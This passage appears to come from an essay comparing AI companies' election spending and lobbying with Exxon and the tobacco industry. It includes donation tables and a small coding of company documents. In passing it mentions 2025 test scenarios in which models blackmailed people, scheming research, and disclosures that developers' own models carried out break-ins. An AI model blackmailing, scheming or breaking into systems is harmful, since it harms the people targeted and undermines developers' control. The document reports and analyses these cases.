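| Greg and Anna Brockman | Their own | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | Company | Leading the Future | $0.1 million |
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $40 million |
| Anthropic employees | Their own | Public First's super PAC | $2.15 million |
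| Dario Amodei | His own | Public First's super PAC | $1 million |

Public First Action had other large donors. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, the group said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, so Anthropic's February payment made up a quarter of the total. Meta instead set up its own political committees and promised them tens of millions of dollars. The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) records only $1.9 million of spending by these committees up to 22 June. Google is not among the named funders of either network.

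#### The race in New York

The clearest conflict between a company's stated policy and its leaders' political spending came in June 2026. On 3 June, OpenAI listed the RAISE Act among the state laws it supported. Later that month Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress after Leading the Future, which had received money from OpenAI's leadership, spent $8 million to defeat him.

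OpenAI can fairly answer that Brockman was spending his own money and that the super PAC makes its own decisions. But a legislator considering a bill like Bores's would have noticed what happened to him, whatever OpenAI's website said, and would have known that Brockman was OpenAI's president.

Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice as much as his opponents spent, and he still lost, so industry money did not simply overwhelm the other side. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million over the whole election and Leading the Future at least $54 million.

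NDTV Profit also reports that Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million after heavy criticism from OpenAI's employees over the Bores race. This is some of the best evidence that staff can restrain a company's leaders, and it resembles employees' opposition to Project Maven. But stopping a political donation is different from getting a finding published or stopping a misleading claim. In October Ron Conway, the fund's only named Democratic donor, also said he would not give again.

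The network then became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but many were in safe seats and some did not share its views. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who came out in favor of state AI regulation.

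The money can still be useful. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election, so a fund set up to prevent new laws can succeed with the support of a minority of senators.

#### How this compares with Exxon's allies

Exxon and ExxonMobil gave $39 million over about 25 years to groups that Supran classes as climate-denying. Leading the Future has spent more than that in about 15 months, before adjusting for inflation. But the content of the messages matters more here than the amount spent. Exxon's allies disputed the science, whereas Leading the Future's declared aim is light federal regulation, which a person can support while believing everything in a system card.

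Leading the Future moves money more like Exxon did. Its non-profit affiliate, Build American AI, campaigns against stricter rules. According to the tracking project Citation Needed, the affiliate does not have to disclose its donors and presents its campaign as having broad public backing. The news site NOTUS reported that it received $5 million from the super PAC in 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's analysis, says that the network also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog accuses it of breaking disclosure rules. Nobody has yet ruled on the complaint.

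One reported episode is closer to the attack on Ben Santer, the climate scientist whom the Global Climate Coalition accused of misconduct. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, mentions an AI company that apparently paid for an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics. The payment is not certain, and one case does not establish a wider campaign.

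Exxon also differs from the AI companies in that no major oil company spent tens of millions of dollars in the 1990s to elect candidates who wanted limits on fossil fuels. Anthropic's critics think it wants rules that would hurt its competitors, but even if they are right, voters and legislators still hear from two well-funded groups that disagree about regulation.

### Eight documents coded

The coding scheme that Supran and Oreskes used on Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil would also work on AI companies. Researchers could, for example, classify each document by whether it acknowledges, doubts or does not mention the claim that advanced models may act against their developers' intentions.

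The table below applies this to OpenAI and Anthropic, using one document of each of four kinds from each company. The documents are hand-picked and date from 2025 and 2026. The safety publications are among each company's best known. The other documents all concern AI policy, AI risks or the election, so the claim could have appeared in any of them.

| Kind of document | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
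| Safety paper or system card | Anti-scheming paper with Apollo Research, September 2025: acknowledges | Claude Opus 4 system card, May 2025: acknowledges |
| Policy proposals | Public policy agenda, June 2026: silent | Amodei's proposals for mandatory testing, June 2026: acknowledges |
| Public post | Lehane's call for national rules, September 2026: acknowledges | *When AI builds itself*, June 2026: acknowledges |
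| Message from a funded group | Leading the Future's statement after the election, November 2026: silent | Public First Action's campaign for two Republicans, February 2026: silent |

Five of the eight acknowledge the claim, three don't mention it, and none casts doubt on it. The coding of Amodei's proposals and the two groups' messages relies on press accounts, which may leave out a relevant sentence. Leading the Future also fits only loosely in OpenAI's column, because its money came from OpenAI's president, not the company.

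OpenAI's agenda was the hardest document to code. It names cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which are mainly dangers from people misusing a model, and never says that a model might act against its developer's instructions. But it suggests that policymakers consider "model containment playbooks", and there is little reason to contain a model that only follows instructions. Supran and Oreskes counted a document as acknowledging a claim if it took the claim for granted. Under that rule, the agenda would move to "acknowledges", bringing the total to six of the eight documents.

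The choice of documents matters as much. When Anthropic announced its second payment to Public First Action, it warned about capable models falling into the wrong hands, according to Hindustan Times. If the table had used that announcement as Anthropic's public post, the entry might well have been "silent".

Eight documents illustrate the method but are too few to show how often the two companies and their allies cast doubt on the claim. If a fifth of everything they published did so, a random sample of eight would still contain no such document about one time in six (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). The table includes only two messages from funded groups, so it could easily miss the kind of advertisement that mattered most at ExxonMobil.

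Neither group's message mentioned that models may disobey. Public First Action's advertisements praised Blackburn's work on children's safety online and Senator Pete Ricketts's support for keeping AI chips from China. The group wants voters to worry about AI, but it apparently thought other subjects would win more votes. This silence does not contradict the published findings, but it means voters hear little about them from either side.

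A proper study would include Google and Meta, collect every advertisement the groups ran, and use coders who did not know which company a text came from. It should also cover share-offering documents. In Anthropic's, the passage on the training delay named theft, a threat from outsiders rather than from the model. Investors would be well placed to compare the risk section with the system cards.

### The comparison with tobacco and oil

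In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published in June 2026, Birhane, Angius and five colleagues tried a larger-scale comparison of the AI industry's influence with that of older industries. According to the University of Edinburgh's announcement, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, AI companies use techniques similar to those of Big Tobacco, Big Pharma and Big Oil.

The researchers first listed 27 ways companies can gain such influence, using earlier studies of tobacco, oil and drug companies and reports on AI. The list includes lobbying, giving jobs to former officials, paying for research and playing down harms. They then read 100 news articles and marked each method they found.

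The team drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that its members had collected and thought relevant. For the other 75, it searched for news from the periods around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025, narrowed the 24,629 results to Reuters articles about AI regulation, and sampled from those.

The team found 249 instances of the 27 methods, and 89 of the 100 articles contained at least one. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the team had collected itself and 3 per cent of the Reuters articles, while moves between government and industry jobs appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. The team's own articles had caught the attention of people worried about corporate influence, so the Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary news coverage. Neither set measures how often companies lobby, since most lobbying never makes the news.

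The coding was also difficult. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same methods for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. They then discussed the disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on. An exact match is hard to reach with 27 options, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 89 per cent agreement that Supran and Oreskes reached using a handful of categories. Still, another team could well get different totals.

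The likeness to tobacco and oil comes more from the study's design than from its results. The researchers based their list of things to look for in AI partly on what those industries had done. They did not code any articles about tobacco or oil, or about an industry with a better reputation. Dairy farmers and railway companies also lobby, meet officials in private and complain of red tape. To compare industries, the same coders would need to read articles about several of them without using a list drawn from the worst.

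Birhane and colleagues are mostly careful in their claims. They call the study descriptive and interpretive, and say it cannot show whether any of the methods changed a law. The university's summary makes stronger claims than the paper does.

Birhane and colleagues cite earlier work that lists preemption, in which a national rule overrides state laws, among the tobacco industry's tactics. Google, Meta and OpenAI all asked for it in 2025. But a company can ask for a single national rule without denying that its product is dangerous. The tobacco companies lost in court because they had deceived smokers, and Birhane and colleagues barely address whether AI companies deceive anyone.

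The researchers found justifications in about half the articles and grouped them into 11 types. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Others appealed to the national interest, competitiveness or inconsistent rules. None of the 11 is a claim that the dangers of AI are unproven, but such claims may still be in the articles, because the researchers counted attempts to play down harms separately, as one of the 27 methods. The most common industry arguments in this sample were about the drawbacks of regulation, whereas Exxon's critics complained mainly about what it said on the science.

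### When the evidence is too weak for a rule

People inside and outside the industry argue that there is too little proof of AI's dangers to justify regulation. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, compares this argument with the tobacco industry's strategy of calling for more research. She quotes S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco while the company was concealing evidence about smoking and later reflected, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

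Green's "always" goes too far. If a legislator had concluded from the contrived blackmail tests of 2025 that office software would soon be blackmailing people, a company would have been right to say the legislator had misread them. British American Tobacco's demand for proof was dishonest because the company already had much of the proof.

Hiscott accepts that the analogy is limited, because some leaders of AI companies talk openly about the risks. Her better argument is that rules that only require a company to test, keep records and report, unlike rules that limit what it may sell, produce the evidence that the sceptics say is missing. A developer is therefore arguing in a circle if it opposes a reporting rule because nobody has reported enough incidents.

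How much proof a rule needs should depend on what it costs. In simplified form, a rule is worth having if

p × r × H > C

where p is the yearly chance of a disaster without the rule, r is the share of that chance the rule removes, H is the harm and C is the yearly cost of the rule. Suppose a reporting rule costs five developers $10 million a year each, or $50 million in total, and removes a tenth of the risk of a $10 billion disaster. It pays for itself if the chance of the disaster is above 5 per cent a year. A ban on new models that cost $5 billion a year and removed half the risk would not pay even if the disaster were certain. These numbers are invented, and counting deaths as well as dollars would change them a great deal. But they show how someone could fairly say that the evidence is too weak for a ban and strong enough for a reporting rule.

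Exxon's history suggests other signs that caution is insincere. One is telling the public mostly about the doubts, so a developer should describe uncertainty to legislators the same way it does in its system cards. Another is citing gaps in knowledge after cutting the research that might have filled them, as Exxon did. A developer that says more evidence is needed should give outside researchers the access to collect it and be able to say what result would change its mind.

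Honest doubts also go out of date, as doubt about human-caused warming did in the 1990s. In June 2025 a developer could truthfully say that models had attacked people or companies only in simulations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all since disclosed break-ins by their own models. If any of the four now told a legislator that the danger exists only in simulations, it would contradict its own disclosures.
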